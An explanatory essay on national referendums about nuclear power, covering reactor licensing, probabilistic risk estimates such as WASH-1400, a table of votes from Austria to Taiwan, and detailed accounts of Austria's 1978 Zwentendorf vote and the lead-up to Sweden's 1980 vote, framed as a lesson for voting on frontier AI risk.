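# National referendums on nuclear power and what they imply for voting on frontier AI risk

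## What a safety regulator decides and what a referendum decides

A referendum on nuclear power is a popular vote on whether a country should build, start, keep or close nuclear reactors. Austria held the first national one in November 1978, over a finished plant that had never gone into service. Switzerland, Sweden, Italy, Lithuania, Bulgaria, Taiwan and Kazakhstan have since held votes of their own. The Swiss have voted several times and are due to vote again on 28 February 2027. These referendums have mainly concerned power plants and plans for new ones, according to *Direkte Demokratie und Atomenergie* (Rehmet 2013), an overview for Mehr Demokratie, a German group that campaigns for direct democracy.

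Reactors also go through review by a safety regulator, the public body that decides whether a reactor's design, site and operation meet the legal safety requirements. Voters can reject a plant that meets every requirement, or approve one that fails the review. Anyone who proposed a direct vote on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, would have to divide decisions between experts and voters in some similar way. Countries have nearly fifty years of experience doing this for nuclear power.

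### What a licence means

A company that wants to build a reactor usually needs permission for the site, for construction and for operation. To get the site approved, it has to show how strong an earthquake could be, how high a river or the sea could rise, how many people live nearby and how they would evacuate. To get permission to build, it submits a design and an analysis of what would happen if pipes broke, pumps stopped or the power failed, and the regulator checks that analysis against its rules. Once the builders have tested the plant and the operators have trained on it, the regulator can grant the operating licence, which the company needs before it can load fuel and run the reactor. The regulator inspects the plant for as long as it runs and can order a shutdown.

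Countries name and divide these steps differently. Switzerland starts with a framework licence, which sets the site and purpose of a new plant. Voters can demand a referendum on this licence, so a popular vote can be part of the licensing procedure.

A safety regulator decides whether a plant meets the legal requirements. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must have "reasonable assurance" that a plant provides "adequate protection" of the public. Neither term means zero danger. The rules may require emergency cooling that can handle the largest pipe break, but a plant that meets them can still have an accident that nobody foresaw or that the rule-makers thought too rare to design against. So the rules already reflect a judgment about acceptable risk, the level of remaining danger that a society or its law will tolerate in return for a benefit. Whether experts or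 voters should set that level is a separate dispute.

### Putting a number on the remaining danger

For a long time nobody could say how large the remaining danger was. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a bad accident could cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, polled experts and put the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission also admitted that nobody knew, or ever would know, the exact figure.

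Probabilistic risk assessment was an attempt to do better than a poll by estimating how often accidents will happen from the failure rates of a plant's parts and operators. The NRC says it examines both the probability of an accident and its possible consequences, and uses it alongside engineers' qualitative judgment. The first full-scale application was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed the study, which took sixty people and various consultants three years and cost about $4 million.

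Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from a first failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, and runs forward in time. It splits at each point where a safeguard could work or fail, such as whether emergency cooling starts or the containment building holds. Some paths end with a melted core, in which the fuel gets so hot that it liquefies and releases its radioactivity. A fault tree runs backward from an unwanted event, such as the failure of emergency cooling, to the combinations of broken valves, failed pumps and human mistakes that could cause it. The team often had no data on how frequently whole systems failed, so it calculated those rates from the failure rates of individual parts, for which it did have data.

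Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and each of two backup pumps fails once in 100 attempts. If the pumps fail independently, both fail together once in 10,000 attempts, so an accident in which the pipe breaks and both pumps fail happens once in 10 million years. Now suppose there is also a one in 1,000 chance that a flood disables both pumps when the pipe breaks. The accident becomes about eleven times more likely, although neither pump is any worse than before. Engineers call this a common cause failure. Such failures account for much of the difficulty in estimating risk, because an analyst has to think of the flood before the calculation can include it.

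Rasmussen's team combined the accident sequences they had identified and estimated about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). For the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by about 1980, this meant a one in 200 chance of a core melt each year.

### Twelve reactors for 25 years

In 1980 two of the three plans on the Swedish ballot allowed the use of "not more than the twelve nuclear reactors" then running, ready or under construction, in the English text that Statistics Sweden's *Resultat från folkomröstningen om kärnkraft den 23 mars 1980* (1980) gives. Suppose that all twelve ran for 25 years. That makes 12 × 25 = 300 reactor-years. If each reactor-year carries an independent chance of one in 20,000, the chance of at least one core melt is

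1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^300 ≈ 0.015, or about 1.5%.

A voter would want to know how much harm a core melt does. According to NRC figures in the same study, the most likely kind causes less than one death and less than a million dollars of damage outside the plant, because the containment building and the ground trap most of the radioactivity. The estimated probability of an accident that kills ten or more people soon afterwards was one in 3 million per reactor per year, or one in 10,000 over 300 reactor-years. These figures exclude cancers that appear decades later, which the study estimated separately.

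The Swedish calculation is only an illustration, since Rasmussen's team studied American plants. They also warned against multiplying their figure by the number of reactors expected in the year 2000, because they thought later designs would be safer. They estimated that their probabilities could be off by a factor of five in either direction, so the 1.5% for the twelve reactors could be anywhere from 0.3% to about 7%.

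In 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) were certain that even this range was too narrow, but they could not say by how much, or whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. The original team had too little data for many parts, used some statistical methods that the reviewers considered plainly wrong, and dealt inadequately with common cause failures. The reviewers also did not believe that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human action added as little to the total as the team had concluded. Other errors pushed the estimate up. The calculation gave no credit to operators who improvise their way out of trouble, and many uncertain inputs were set cautiously out of regulatory habit.

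In *Nuclear Reactors*, a broadcast of the American television program The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, an interviewer asked Lewis whether this meant that the findings might be right but nobody could measure whether they were, and he answered, "That's exactly right."

Operating experience could not settle the matter either. Lewis and colleagues counted about 300 reactor-years of commercial operation with the largest American reactors, during which no core had melted. But even if the true rate had been one meltdown per 1,000 reactor-years, twenty times the study's estimate, there would still have been about a three-in-four chance of seeing none in that time. The physicist Frank von Hippel, one of the reviewers, went further than the others and doubted that the method could ever give high confidence in a rate well below what experience had already shown.

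*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, by Science Applications, Inc., gave the nuclear industry's answer, drawing on work by the industry's research body, the Electric Power Research Institute. It agreed that the error bars were too small, by a factor of 13, but argued that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high and at worst less than four times too low. If those factors held for core melts, the chance for the twelve reactors would most likely be about 0.1%, and at most about 6%. This defended the reactors more than the study, since both sides had now rejected the study's claim to precision.

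The reviewers called the method sound and urged the NRC to use it more, above all to compare one accident sequence with another, where an error common to both matters less. The NRC agreed. In January 1979 its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a policy statement in which the Commission supported wider use of risk assessment in regulation, but withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and no longer regarded the overall risk estimate as reliable. Regulators could still use the method to decide which faults to fix first, but voters could no longer rely on its estimate of overall risk, the number that mattered most to a referendum.

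### Three accidents

On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after that statement, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. The containment building held, and the small release of radioactivity had no detectable effect on health.

On 26 April 1986, a power surge during a test destroyed a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The reactor had no Western-style containment building, and radioactive material spread across Europe. About thirty workers and firefighters died within months, and the authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people that year. Estimates of later cancer deaths start in the thousands.

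On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and a tsunami then flooded its backup generators. This common-cause failure led to the melting of three reactor cores. More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes, and the evacuation killed far more people than radiation is thought to have killed.

Rasmussen's study had identified small coolant leaks and human error as important contributors to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC paid too little attention to this. The Three Mile Island accident involved both. A short NRC history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), credits the accident with saving the study from irrelevance. But the accident also cast doubt on the study's headline estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the chance of a melt during the first 300 or so reactor-years of large American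 plants was about 1.5%, the same as in the Swedish example, yet a partial melt occurred within months of the reviewers' count. That may have been bad luck, and one accident cannot establish a rate, but it is a reason to take the upper part of the range seriously.

### The part that the number leaves open

Suppose every engineer agreed that the chance of a core melt was 1.5%. Two voters who both accepted that figure could still vote in opposite ways without either making a mistake. One lives far from any reactor, heats her house with electricity and fears another oil crisis. The other farms downwind of the plant, could lose land his family has worked for generations, and would rather pay more for power. The figure doesn't cover what the electricity is worth, how much the alternatives would cost or how many people they would kill, or whether it is fair that some people carry the danger while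 others get the benefit.

Rasmussen's team did not judge whether the risk was acceptable. The summary of their study left that to "a broader segment of society" than the one involved in the work. But the same summary compared reactors with hurricanes, air crashes and meteorites, and always placed reactors far down the scale, which strongly suggested that the risk was acceptable. A later NRC history faults the summary for giving an assurance that the limited data did not justify. Lewis and colleagues objected to using the study to judge acceptability at all. They pointed out that the choice about nuclear power depends at least as much on the spread of nuclear weapons, radioactive waste and other sources of energy as on reactor safety.

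However, the voter's choice depends partly on the estimate. A voter who would accept a 1.5% risk might refuse a 7% risk, so when experts disagree about the uncertainty, the estimate a voter relies on can determine the vote. Leaving facts to the regulator and values to the voter is useful, but the two can be fully separated only where the facts are well established.

In some referendums, the ballot text has separated what voters decide from what depends on a safety assessment. Under the first two Swedish plans, voters would set the maximum number of reactors, and the order in which they closed would depend on safety. The third plan would have closed the six running reactors within ten years, or immediately if safety analyses required it. In 2025 Taiwan asked its voters whether a closed plant should run again once the authorities had confirmed it was safe.

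### Types of referendum

"Referendum" here means any popular vote on a question rather than on candidates. The effect of the result depends on the legal type of referendum. Sweden's was consultative, so the result did not legally bind parliament or government, even if politicians promised to respect it. Austria's was a vote on a bill. Austria-Forum's *Volksabstimmung* explains that a majority of the National Council, the lower house of parliament, can submit a law to the voters. The ballot concerned the Council's bill of 28 June 1978 on the peaceful use of nuclear energy. Its wording appears in Stadtamt Pregarten's *Volksabstimmungen* (2020), the voting records of a small town. A majority voted against the bill, so it did not become law.

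Italy's abrogative referendums can only strike out an existing law or part of one, so a question about nuclear power has to be about particular clauses.

In Switzerland, citizens can bring a constitutional amendment to a vote by collecting signatures. This is called a popular initiative, and it passes only if a majority of voters and a majority of cantons both accept it. The nuclear initiative of 18 February 1979 lost the popular vote by 920,480 to 965,927 and the cantons by 9 to 14, according to Swissvotes, a database of Swiss votes. If about 23,000 voters had switched sides, it would have won the popular vote, but it would also have needed three more cantons. An optional referendum, which is held on an act or decision of parliament if 50,000 voters demand it, is easier to win because it needs only a majority of those voting. The revised Atomic Energy Act passed this way three months later,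 by 982,634 votes to 444,422 in the count that the Swiss Federal Council (1979) certified.

Many countries also require a minimum turnout or a minimum number of yes votes for a result to take effect. Under a turnout requirement, voting no can help a proposal pass. An Italian referendum to repeal a law, for example, is valid only if a majority of the electorate votes. In an electorate of 1,000, if 480 people vote yes and the rest stay at home, the result is void. If 30 opponents also vote, turnout rises to 510, the result is valid, and the yes side wins by 480 to 30. Taiwan instead requires that yes votes outnumber no votes and equal at least a quarter of the electorate, so a no vote can never help the proposal.

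A binding no vote can stop a nuclear plant whatever the regulator has found, but a yes vote doesn't guarantee that the plant will be built, because the company still needs licences, which the regulator may refuse.

In the table below, the Swedish figures come from Statistics Sweden and the Austrian figures from Austria-Forum. The turnout for the Swiss vote of May 1979 comes from the Schweizerische Gesellschaft für praktische Sozialforschung's *Analyse der eidgenössischen Abstimmung vom 20. Mai 1979*. Percentages from 1984 onward are approximate and are not based on official returns.

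| Date | Country and legal type | Question in brief | Result | Turnout | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Nov 1978 | Austria, vote on a bill | Start up the Zwentendorf plant? | 50.5% no | 64.1% | Bill did not become law |
| 18 Feb 1979 | Switzerland, popular initiative | Make new plants depend on the consent of voters nearby? | 51.2% no; cantons 9 to 14 | About 50% | Constitution unchanged |
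| 20 May 1979 | Switzerland, optional referendum | Accept the revised Atomic Energy Act? | 68.9% yes | 37% | Revision became law |
| 23 Mar 1980 | Sweden, consultative referendum | Which of three phase-out plans? | Line 1: 18.9%; Line 2: 39.1%; Line 3: 38.7%; blank: 3.3% | 75.6% | Not binding |
| 23 Sep 1984 | Switzerland, popular initiative | Build no further plants? | 55% no | 42% | Constitution unchanged |
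| 8–9 Nov 1987 | Italy, abrogative referendum (three questions) | Strike out clauses on siting, payments to host municipalities and plants abroad? | 72% to 81% yes | 65% | Clauses repealed |
| 23 Sep 1990 | Switzerland, popular initiative | Phase out nuclear power? | 53% no | 40% | Constitution unchanged |
| 23 Sep 1990 | Switzerland, popular initiative | Halt new plants for ten years? | 55% yes | 40% | Halt entered the constitution |
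| 18 May 2003 | Switzerland, popular initiative | Phase out nuclear power? | 66% no | 50% | Constitution unchanged |
| 18 May 2003 | Switzerland, popular initiative | Renew the halt on new plants? | 58% no | 50% | Constitution unchanged |
| 12 Oct 2008 | Lithuania, consultative referendum | Keep the Ignalina plant running longer? | About nine in ten yes | 48% | Void: turnout below half |
| 12–13 Jun 2011 | Italy, abrogative referendum | Strike out the clauses that allowed a return to nuclear power? | 94% yes | 55% | Clauses repealed |
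| 14 Oct 2012 | Lithuania, consultative referendum | Build a new plant at Visaginas? | Nearly two thirds no | 53% | Valid but not binding |
| 27 Jan 2013 | Bulgaria, national referendum with a turnout threshold | Develop nuclear power by building a new plant? | 61% yes | 20% | Not binding; question went to parliament |
| 27 Nov 2016 | Switzerland, popular initiative | Phase out nuclear power, with a 45-year limit per reactor? | 54% no | 45% | Constitution unchanged |
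| 21 May 2017 | Switzerland, optional referendum | Accept the Energy Act, with its ban on new plants? | 58% yes | 43% | Act and ban became law |
| 24 Nov 2018 | Taiwan, citizen-initiated referendum | Repeal the clause ending nuclear power by 2025? | 59% yes | 55% | Clause repealed |
| 18 Dec 2021 | Taiwan, citizen-initiated referendum | Start up the fourth plant? | 53% no | 41% | Proposal failed |
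| 6 Oct 2024 | Kazakhstan, referendum called by the president | Build a nuclear power plant? | 71% yes | 64% | Construction approved in principle |
| 23 Aug 2025 | Taiwan, referendum called by parliament | Restart the Maanshan plant once the authorities confirm its safety? | 74% yes | 30% | Failed: yes votes below a quarter of the electorate |

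## Austria rejects a finished reactor, 1978

The reactor that Austrians voted on in 1978 stood at Zwentendorf, on the Danube about 35 km west of Vienna. The national electricity company, the Verbund, owned it together with seven provincial utilities. It was a boiling water reactor with a capacity of about 730 megawatts. Planners expected it to supply about a tenth of Austria's electricity, according to Nuclear Heritage Network's *Anti-nuclear Movement in Austria*, and they wanted three such plants by 1985.

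Few Austrians objected at first. The owners chose the site in 1969 under a People's Party government, and construction began in 1972 under the Socialists. Both parties supported the plant, as did the trade unions and employers' associations, which settled much of Austria's economic policy between them. In the first half of the 1970s, more than half of the people in the region favoured the plant and over 30% were indifferent, according to Bayer's *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich*, a study of the anti-nuclear movement and the parliamentary debates. The few opponents had little chance to be heard. When one of them, Walter Soyka, came to the 1972 hearing on the construction permit with powers of attorney from more than 900 people, the state police ended his protest by making him leave the room.

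Opposition first grew around other plants. In Vorarlberg, Austria's westernmost province, about 20,000 people demonstrated against a planned Swiss reactor at Rüthi, a few kilometres across the border. In Upper Austria, local groups fought the country's second plant, at St. Pantaleon, until the government postponed it. In 1975 and 1976, such groups formed a national organisation, the Initiative of Austrian Opponents of Nuclear Power Plants. It had four demands: no start-up at Zwentendorf, no further plants in Austria, none near its borders, and no storage of nuclear waste in the country.

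### The information campaign

In the autumn of 1976 the government of Bruno Kreisky, the Socialist chancellor, began a public information campaign. It held evening panel discussions around the country, where experts set out the arguments for and against nuclear power. The organisers assumed that people distrusted the technology because they knew too little about it, and that a fair hearing of both sides would calm them.

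Hardly any undecided people came. Opponents filled the halls in the autumn of 1976 and the spring of 1977, called the government's experts lobbyists, and argued with them in front of national reporters. Bayer stresses how unusual it looked in Austria at the time for young women with no official position to publicly challenge professors and politicians. The campaign also gave the scattered local groups a common target. The political scientist Herbert Gottweis, writing in Forum Politische Bildung's *Volksabstimmung Zwentendorf* (1998), credits it with uniting them nationally and cites estimates that the movement reached about 500,000 people at its peak.

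*Das Atomkraftwerk Zwentendorf* follows the dispute through Austrian public radio news programmes, where scientists had almost all agreed in the 1960s but increasingly contradicted each other from 1976. Its author, Hubauer, thinks that people became less sure about nuclear power the more they heard about it, and that doubt then led many to decide against it.

People who cannot check the physics can still compare experts' predictions with what happened. In 1969 Michael Higatsberger, the head of Austria's nuclear research centre, told listeners that engineers had found such clear solutions that radioactivity could not, as far as anyone could judge, escape from a power reactor. To show that a reactor could safely stand near a city, he said that New York was about to build a large one in the middle of Manhattan, but the city never got one. In June 1976 the Verbund's director, Erbacher, warned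 that Austria would probably have to restrict electricity use if Zwentendorf was not running by the end of 1977. The plant missed that date, and Austrians had been through a winter without it by the day of the vote.

The panels could also mislead, because a discussion with one speaker from each side makes specialists look evenly split even when 95 of 100 agree. Neither Bayer nor Hubauer reports how Austrian specialists as a whole divided, so it is hard to say how far the panels exaggerated the disagreement. But the disagreement was real. Two months before the vote, Lewis and colleagues told the American regulator that the best available estimate of reactor risk was much less certain than its makers had claimed. Voters who concluded from the panels that nobody knew the risk precisely were right.

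### Why Kreisky called a vote

Kreisky had wanted all three parties in parliament to approve the start-up together. The small Freedom Party had moved away from nuclear power in 1972, so he then asked only for the consent of the People's Party. Much of that party, especially its industrial wing, wanted the plant to open. But its chairman, Josef Taus, broke off talks with Kreisky in the summer of 1978 and committed the party to a position both wings could accept. It would support nuclear power in principle, but only once the safety questions were answered, and it held that they had not been. *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*, a text by the House of Austrian History, a museum in Vienna, dates the party's withdrawal of support to 1977. In Bayer's more detailed account, the party wavered for some time before Taus settled its new position. Bayer also sees an electoral motive, since the Swedish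 opposition had come to power in 1976 after campaigning on nuclear power.

The Socialists had a three-seat majority and could have opened the plant alone, but a few months before an election they would have taken sole responsibility for a project that both parties had begun. They were also split. The trade unions wanted the plant, while the party feared losing voters who cared about the environment, according to the Library of Congress's Country Studies. Kreisky tried to win over individual People's Party members of parliament and failed, according to hdgö's *Protests and Referendum Against the Zwentendorf Nuclear Power Plant*. He then adopted the idea of a referendum, which the Socialist youth organisation, activists and the Federation of Industry had all suggested and he had until then rejected. Polls gave the plant's supporters a clear lead, so he could expect voters to approve it and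 spare his party the blame.

### What the authorities had approved

When parliament banned nuclear power in December 1978, Zwentendorf's owner had still not received the start-up permit under the Radiation Protection Act, according to a lower court's finding quoted in VfGH (1983), a ruling of Austria's Constitutional Court. PLAGE's *Austria's 1978 Referendum on Nuclear Power*, by an activist from a Salzburg anti-nuclear group who had campaigned against the plant, is therefore wrong to claim that the plant had every authorisation it needed.

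The authorities had approved the plant in stages. In November 1971 a ministry declared the project useful for the electricity supply, and in April 1972 the owner received a partial construction permit. Officials later demanded more safety measures, which contributed to a year's delay. Hubauer describes the quality checks as very thorough and notes that West Germany later made some of the Austrian test methods compulsory. By the end of 1977 the plant was ready for trial operation. Army helicopters flew in the fuel in January 1978, after a communist group had exposed a plan to deliver it in secret. The plant still did not have its final operating licence.

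The Health Ministry was in charge of protecting the public from radiation. Pindur, the head of the responsible section, said in a radio interview in October 1976 that Parliament had made the political decision to allow nuclear plants under certain conditions. The law described those conditions only in general terms, he explained, and his officials had to work out what they meant for a particular wall or radiation dose. The ministry lacked the expertise to do this alone and relied on outside scientists.

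The voters therefore decided before the safety regulator had made its final decision. The second section of the statute on the ballot would itself have granted permission to start Zwentendorf. It is unclear whether the owner would still have needed the ministry's permit after a yes vote. If not, a majority of voters would have made a decision that the Radiation Protection Act had assigned to specialists.

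### Earthquakes and waste

The longest technical argument was about the site. Hubauer calls the geological and hydrological report on it an inexhaustible source of dispute. The best-known critic, Alexander Tollmann, considered the site unsafe because of earthquakes, and his objection carried weight because he was a professor of geology. He led the Working Group No to Zwentendorf, which attracted the movement's middle-class supporters, while the left stayed with the older national organisation.

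A rough calculation shows how competent people could disagree about the earthquake risk. In 1590 a strong earthquake damaged Vienna; it struck about 20 km from where the reactor was later built. Suppose it was the only one of that size nearby in 400 years. If such earthquakes happen once a century on average, the chance of seeing no more than one in 400 years is about 9%. If they happen once in 4,000 years, the chance of seeing at least one is also about 9%. The historical record cannot rule out either rate. Over a reactor's working life of 40 years, the first rate implies a 33% chance of another such earthquake, and the second a 1% chance.

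Engineers can design a plant to withstand an earthquake, but they have to decide how strong an earthquake to design for, based on the same thin record. A mistake is especially dangerous because an earthquake can disable several safeguards at once, which is known as a common cause failure.

The waste problem was easier to grasp. Spent fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and Austria had nowhere to put it. Hubauer names waste as one of the issues that did most to turn Austrians against nuclear power, and finds that politicians had little more than vague plans for it. Naturschutzbund, an Austrian conservation group, recalls massive local resistance when the government considered storing waste in the Waldviertel, a rural area in northern Lower Austria. The governor of Lower Austria, Andreas Maurer, had celebrated when his province won the reactor, but he also opposed the storage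 site.

The plant would have begun to produce waste before anyone knew where it would go. Its supporters could fairly complain that the anti-nuclear movement criticised the lack of a repository while demanding that Austria never build one, but voters faced the same problem whoever was to blame.

### A margin of 29,469 votes

On 5 November 1978, 1,606,308 people (50.47%) voted against the statute and 1,576,839 (49.53%) voted for it, with a turnout of 64.1%. The difference was 29,469 votes. If 14,735 people, fewer than one in 200 of those who cast a valid vote, had switched from no to yes, the yes side would have won.

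The provinces voted very differently. The table combines Bayer's results for seven of the nine with Hubauer's figures on who owned the plant.

| Province | No votes | Share of the plant owned by the provincial utility |
|---|---|---|
| Vorarlberg | 84.4% | 1.67% |
| Tyrol | 65.8% | 13.34% |
| Salzburg | 56.7% | 2.5% |
| Styria | 47.2% | 10% |
| Carinthia | 45.9% | 3.33% |
| Vienna | 44.6% | none |
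| Burgenland | 40.2% | none |

Owning part of the plant did not make a province more likely to support it. Tyrol's utility held the largest provincial stake, yet two thirds of Tyrol's voters rejected the reactor. Bayer points instead to industrial areas tending to vote yes and farming areas no, and to weaker support near nuclear plants, in Austria or abroad. Vorarlberg fits this second pattern, since its people had fought the Swiss plant at Rüthi for years with the support of the largest regional newspaper. Vienna was the big city closest to Zwentendorf and still voted yes, but it was also an industrial city and a Socialist stronghold.

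### Did the voters judge Kreisky?

About two weeks before the vote, Kreisky hinted that he might resign if he lost. "I do not want to say that I will definitely not resign," he told reporters, adding that a defeat would not leave him unaffected. Bayer reads this as an attempt to bring out Socialist voters as support weakened in the polls. Many Austrians have since believed that it caused the defeat instead, because opponents of Kreisky who had nothing against nuclear power voted no to get rid of him.

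*The nuclear power referendum in Austria* (Pelinka, 1983) describes the campaign as indirectly a confrontation between government and opposition, in which the unions and employers' associations backed the government and lost with it. According to hdgö, People's Party members became especially active against the plant after Kreisky's remark. The party officially told its supporters to vote according to their conscience, but Taus himself called for a no vote.

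Bayer considers the People's Party's silence more important than the votes of Kreisky's enemies. He argues that most of the party's supporters who favoured nuclear power stayed at home because it did not ask them to vote. His evidence is that turnout was low in districts and municipalities where the party dominated. But low turnout does not show who stayed at home. If 40% of eligible voters in a People's Party village did not vote, the village's result would be the same whether they were supporters of the plant who had no instructions from their party or opponents who did not want to contradict the local employer.

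PLAGE's *„Kreisky-Effekt“ zugunsten des Nein*, by the same Salzburg campaigner, reports a survey of individuals that gives a different picture. In June and July 1980 the Institut für Grundlagenforschung, a research institute in Salzburg, asked 1,500 Austrians how they would vote if the referendum were held again the following Sunday. Overall, 52.5% were against the plant, but among those certain to vote, 51.4% were in favour. Opponents were more likely to say that they would not or might not vote, and the institute found that most of these opponents were Socialists who would rather stay at home than vote against their party. If the same thing happened in 1978, Kreisky's involvement reduced the no vote.

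The survey is useful because respondents were asked about the reactor when Kreisky's job no longer depended on the answer, and opposition was about as strong as before. But it cannot show what people did two years earlier. The differences are also small, and a random sample of 1,500 has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, or more for those certain to vote, so the survey does not establish which side would have won a second vote in 1980.

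The parliamentary election of May 1979 is another test of whether Austrians wanted to remove Kreisky when they rejected the reactor. Six months after the referendum, they gave his party 51.02% of the vote, its best result ever. Turnout was much higher than in the referendum, so the two electorates were not the same. Even so, voters had an easy opportunity to remove Kreisky in May and did not take it. *The Austrian nuclear power referendum and its influence* (Gehmacher and Plasser, 1980), a paper for the polling company GfK, uses survey data to study how the nuclear issue affected the election.

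The margin was so narrow that Kreisky's remark could have decided the outcome, though it might have moved votes in either direction. But it is a poor explanation for most of the 1.6 million no votes, since it cannot account for the 84% no in Vorarlberg, where people had been demonstrating against nuclear power years before he made it, or for the continued opposition in 1980. Party loyalty influenced who voted and how some of them voted. Yet the reactor itself had divided the country, and many who rejected it were willing to keep the chancellor who had promoted it.

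### From a failed statute to a ban

Sources disagree about whether the result was legally binding. The Press' *Kreisky may quit over atom poll* (1978), a Reuters report in a New Zealand newspaper, called the referendum constitutionally non-binding, while PLAGE, looking back in 1998, called it binding. The no vote bound parliament in one respect, because the statute permitting nuclear power could not take effect. But the vote did not ban nuclear power, and parliament had to pass a ban itself.

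Parliament unanimously passed a law on 15 December 1978 that banned building nuclear fission plants to supply electricity and starting up any that already existed. The parliamentary committee that prepared the law, whose report the VfGH quotes, said the vote was without doubt an instruction not to start Zwentendorf. The committee also declared that any repeal should go to the voters. Kreisky offered his resignation to his party, which declined it, and the ban kept the subject out of the 1979 election campaign.

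The owner mothballed the reactor instead of dismantling it, which was possible because it had never run. Even trial operation would have made the reactor and its main cooling circuit radioactive, and closing it would then have been much harder. The referendum came at the last moment when Austria could abandon the reactor without contaminated equipment, though by then the owner had spent most of the money.

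The owners had expected to pay 5.2 billion schillings. In 1981 they sued the state for about 7.2 billion in compensation, plus interest and demolition costs. The district court in Tulln rejected the claim because the owners had never received the start-up permit, so the ban had not taken away any right to run the plant. The appeal court thought that a power station that could never produce power had lost the substance of its value, and asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the ban. The Constitutional Court refused in December 1983. Under its case law an expropriation requires property to pass to someone else, and it held that the ban limited only one way of generating energy. Hubauer puts the accumulated cost at 14 billion schillings (about €1 billion at the later conversion rate) by March 1985, when the owners decided to liquidate the project quietly.

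The utilities also built a coal-fired power station at Dürnrohr, near the idle reactor, and connected it to power lines meant for Zwentendorf. It began operating in the late 1980s and burned coal until 2019. A coal plant pollutes the air whenever it runs, even without an accident. The ballot had asked Austrians whether to accept the danger of the reactor but not what they would accept in its place.

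### Attempts to reverse the vote

The unions, the employers and much of the Socialist Party never gave up on the plant. In autumn 1980 a union-led petition for nuclear power did comparatively well, while a petition against it, started within the People's Party, fell short of expectations. Bayer reports that polls in the first half of the 1980s showed a clear shift in favour of opening Zwentendorf.

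He searched the minutes of every National Council sitting between the referendum and Chernobyl for contributions on nuclear power, and compared how each party's arguments changed. In public the two large parties attacked each other, but speakers from both repeatedly said that only another referendum could undo the first. Socialist speakers also tried to make it easy for the People's Party to join them. In 1984 the new chancellor, Fred Sinowatz, called for a national consensus on a second vote.

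On 21 March 1985 the National Council voted on a Socialist motion to hold another referendum. The Socialists had freed their members from party discipline and invited the other parties to do the same. During the debate one of their members, Franz Köck, argued that nuclear power was safe because nothing catastrophic had happened at any of the more than 350 nuclear plants around the world. The motion received 91 votes to 90. That was enough under the constitution, but the Socialists had committed themselves to a two-thirds majority, so it failed. The People's Party had voted against it as a bloc. In Bayer's view, its leaders feared that the Socialists would claim an agreement as their own victory.

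Thirteen months later a reactor at Chernobyl exploded. Within days of learning how serious the accident was, both candidates in the presidential election, the mayor of Vienna and his deputy, and finally Sinowatz said that Zwentendorf must never open. In 1999 parliament wrote the ban into the constitution, so repealing it now requires a two-thirds majority.

### A consensus from above

Bayer concludes that Austria's consensus against nuclear power came largely from above, although Austrians often describe it as a victory that ordinary people won in 1978. The vote split the country in half, and support for the plant then grew. The anti-nuclear movement largely disappeared after the referendum, and Bayer finds no evidence that it influenced parliament in the following years. The reactor stayed closed in 1985 because a deal between two parties failed. After Chernobyl, the same parties found that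 they could present opposition to nuclear power as part of being Austrian, and the referendum became the beginning of that story.

Müller, in *Austria*, a chapter on the country's nuclear policy since the 1950s, also treats the parties as the main actors, but argues that they responded to public opinion, giving up policies they preferred in order to win votes or office. The evidence from 1978 to 1985 favours Bayer, because the plant stayed shut even as opinion moved in its favour. The weeks after Chernobyl are harder to interpret. Leaders and voters learned of the accident at the same time, and politicians who spoke out within days may have been leading the public or guessing where opinion would go. PLAGE, a campaign group, claims that 85% to 90% of Austrians have opposed nuclear power since 1986. If so, that would explain why no large party tried again.

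In June 2021 the government of Sebastian Kurz, of the People's Party, said Austria still considered nuclear power "neither sustainable nor safe" (The Local, *Why is Austria so anti nuclear power?*, 2021). The referendum did not create that agreement, but the promise to ask voters again before opening the plant kept it closed for more than seven years, long enough for the Chernobyl disaster to change the minds of the people who had wanted to run it.

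## Sweden votes on three phase-out plans, 1980

Sweden had far more at stake than Austria when it voted on 23 March 1980. It had six reactors in operation, four finished ones waiting for fuel, and two under construction. Until 1973 every party in parliament had supported nuclear power. According to *National referendum on nuclear power* (Niblaeus, 1980), parliament had approved eleven reactors unanimously and with little discussion, and the power industry planned at least 24.

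In 1973 the Centre Party, a former farmers' party that was gaining city voters, turned against nuclear power, mainly because of the waste. Its leader, Thorbjörn Fälldin, campaigned in the 1976 election on a promise to start no new reactors and to close the existing ones by 1985, according to *Opposition to nuclear power*, a history by the state-owned utility Vattenfall. The Social Democrats, who wanted 13 reactors, lost power after 44 years, and Fälldin became prime minister. But his coalition partners, the Conservatives and the Liberals, supported nuclear power. They got him to let a finished reactor start, and he lost much of his credibility as a result. In October 1978 the coalition broke up over nuclear power.

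The Left Party Communists had asked for a referendum several times, and the majority in Riksdagen, the Swedish parliament, had refused each time, as the party complained in a motion. Olof Palme, the Social Democratic leader, had also opposed a referendum, but he changed his mind on 4 April 1979, after a week of intense news coverage of the Three Mile Island accident. Lofstedt (1992), in *Saving Swedish Energy Policy*, attributes this to Palme's fear of losing more anti-nuclear voters to the Centre Party in the September election. The other parties agreed to a referendum within hours.

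The referendum was set for the spring after the election, so nuclear power played only a small part in the election itself. Parliament banned owners from loading fuel into new reactors until the referendum. In a motion to parliament, critics blamed the delay on the Social Democrats' sudden reversal and estimated the cost at no less than five billion kronor.

### Two options become three

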